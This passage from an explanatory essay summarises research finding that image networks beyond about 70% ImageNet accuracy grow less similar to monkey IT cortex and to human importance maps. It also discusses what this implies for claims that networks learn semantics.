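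A model might label every picture correctly but do so by different means from people. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined whether more accurate networks also resemble primate vision more closely. For years, as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their internal activity better predicted how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys respond to the same pictures.

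The trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best networks at that accuracy explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less. Linsley and colleagues also compared hundreds of networks, including CNNs, vision transformers and models with CLIP-style pretraining, with recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of each picture. About 30% of these networks matched human accuracy, but similarity to IT again rose and then fell as accuracy increased. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, was no more similar to IT than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

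Linsley and colleagues also compared networks with people directly. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers then mapped which pixels most affected each network's answer and correlated these maps with the human ones. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes, whose map accounted for about half the variation in the human one, and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. Some of these relied on backgrounds or watermarks that people considered unimportant.

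One possible explanation, according to Linsley and colleagues, is that the most accurate networks have found visual strategies that primates don't use. Size, architecture and the amount of training data didn't explain why some of the more accurate networks resembled IT more than others. But networks did become more like IT when the researchers trained them to base their answers on the same parts of a picture as people do. The outcome depended on what training rewarded, as it did in the experiments with negatives and with counting.

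The decline counts against the strictest reading of "learning semantics", on which a network must use the features that people use. It isn't evidence of memorisation, because features that people don't use, such as a watermark or a background texture, can still help to classify thousands of new pictures. The maps also show only where the useful pixels are, so a person who relies on the shape of a dog's head and a network that relies on the texture of the fur there could have similar maps.

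Models that resemble primate vision more closely would not necessarily tolerate negatives better. In the 2025 recordings from macaques, contrast polarity had its strongest effect in IT, the region these comparisons use as their standard.
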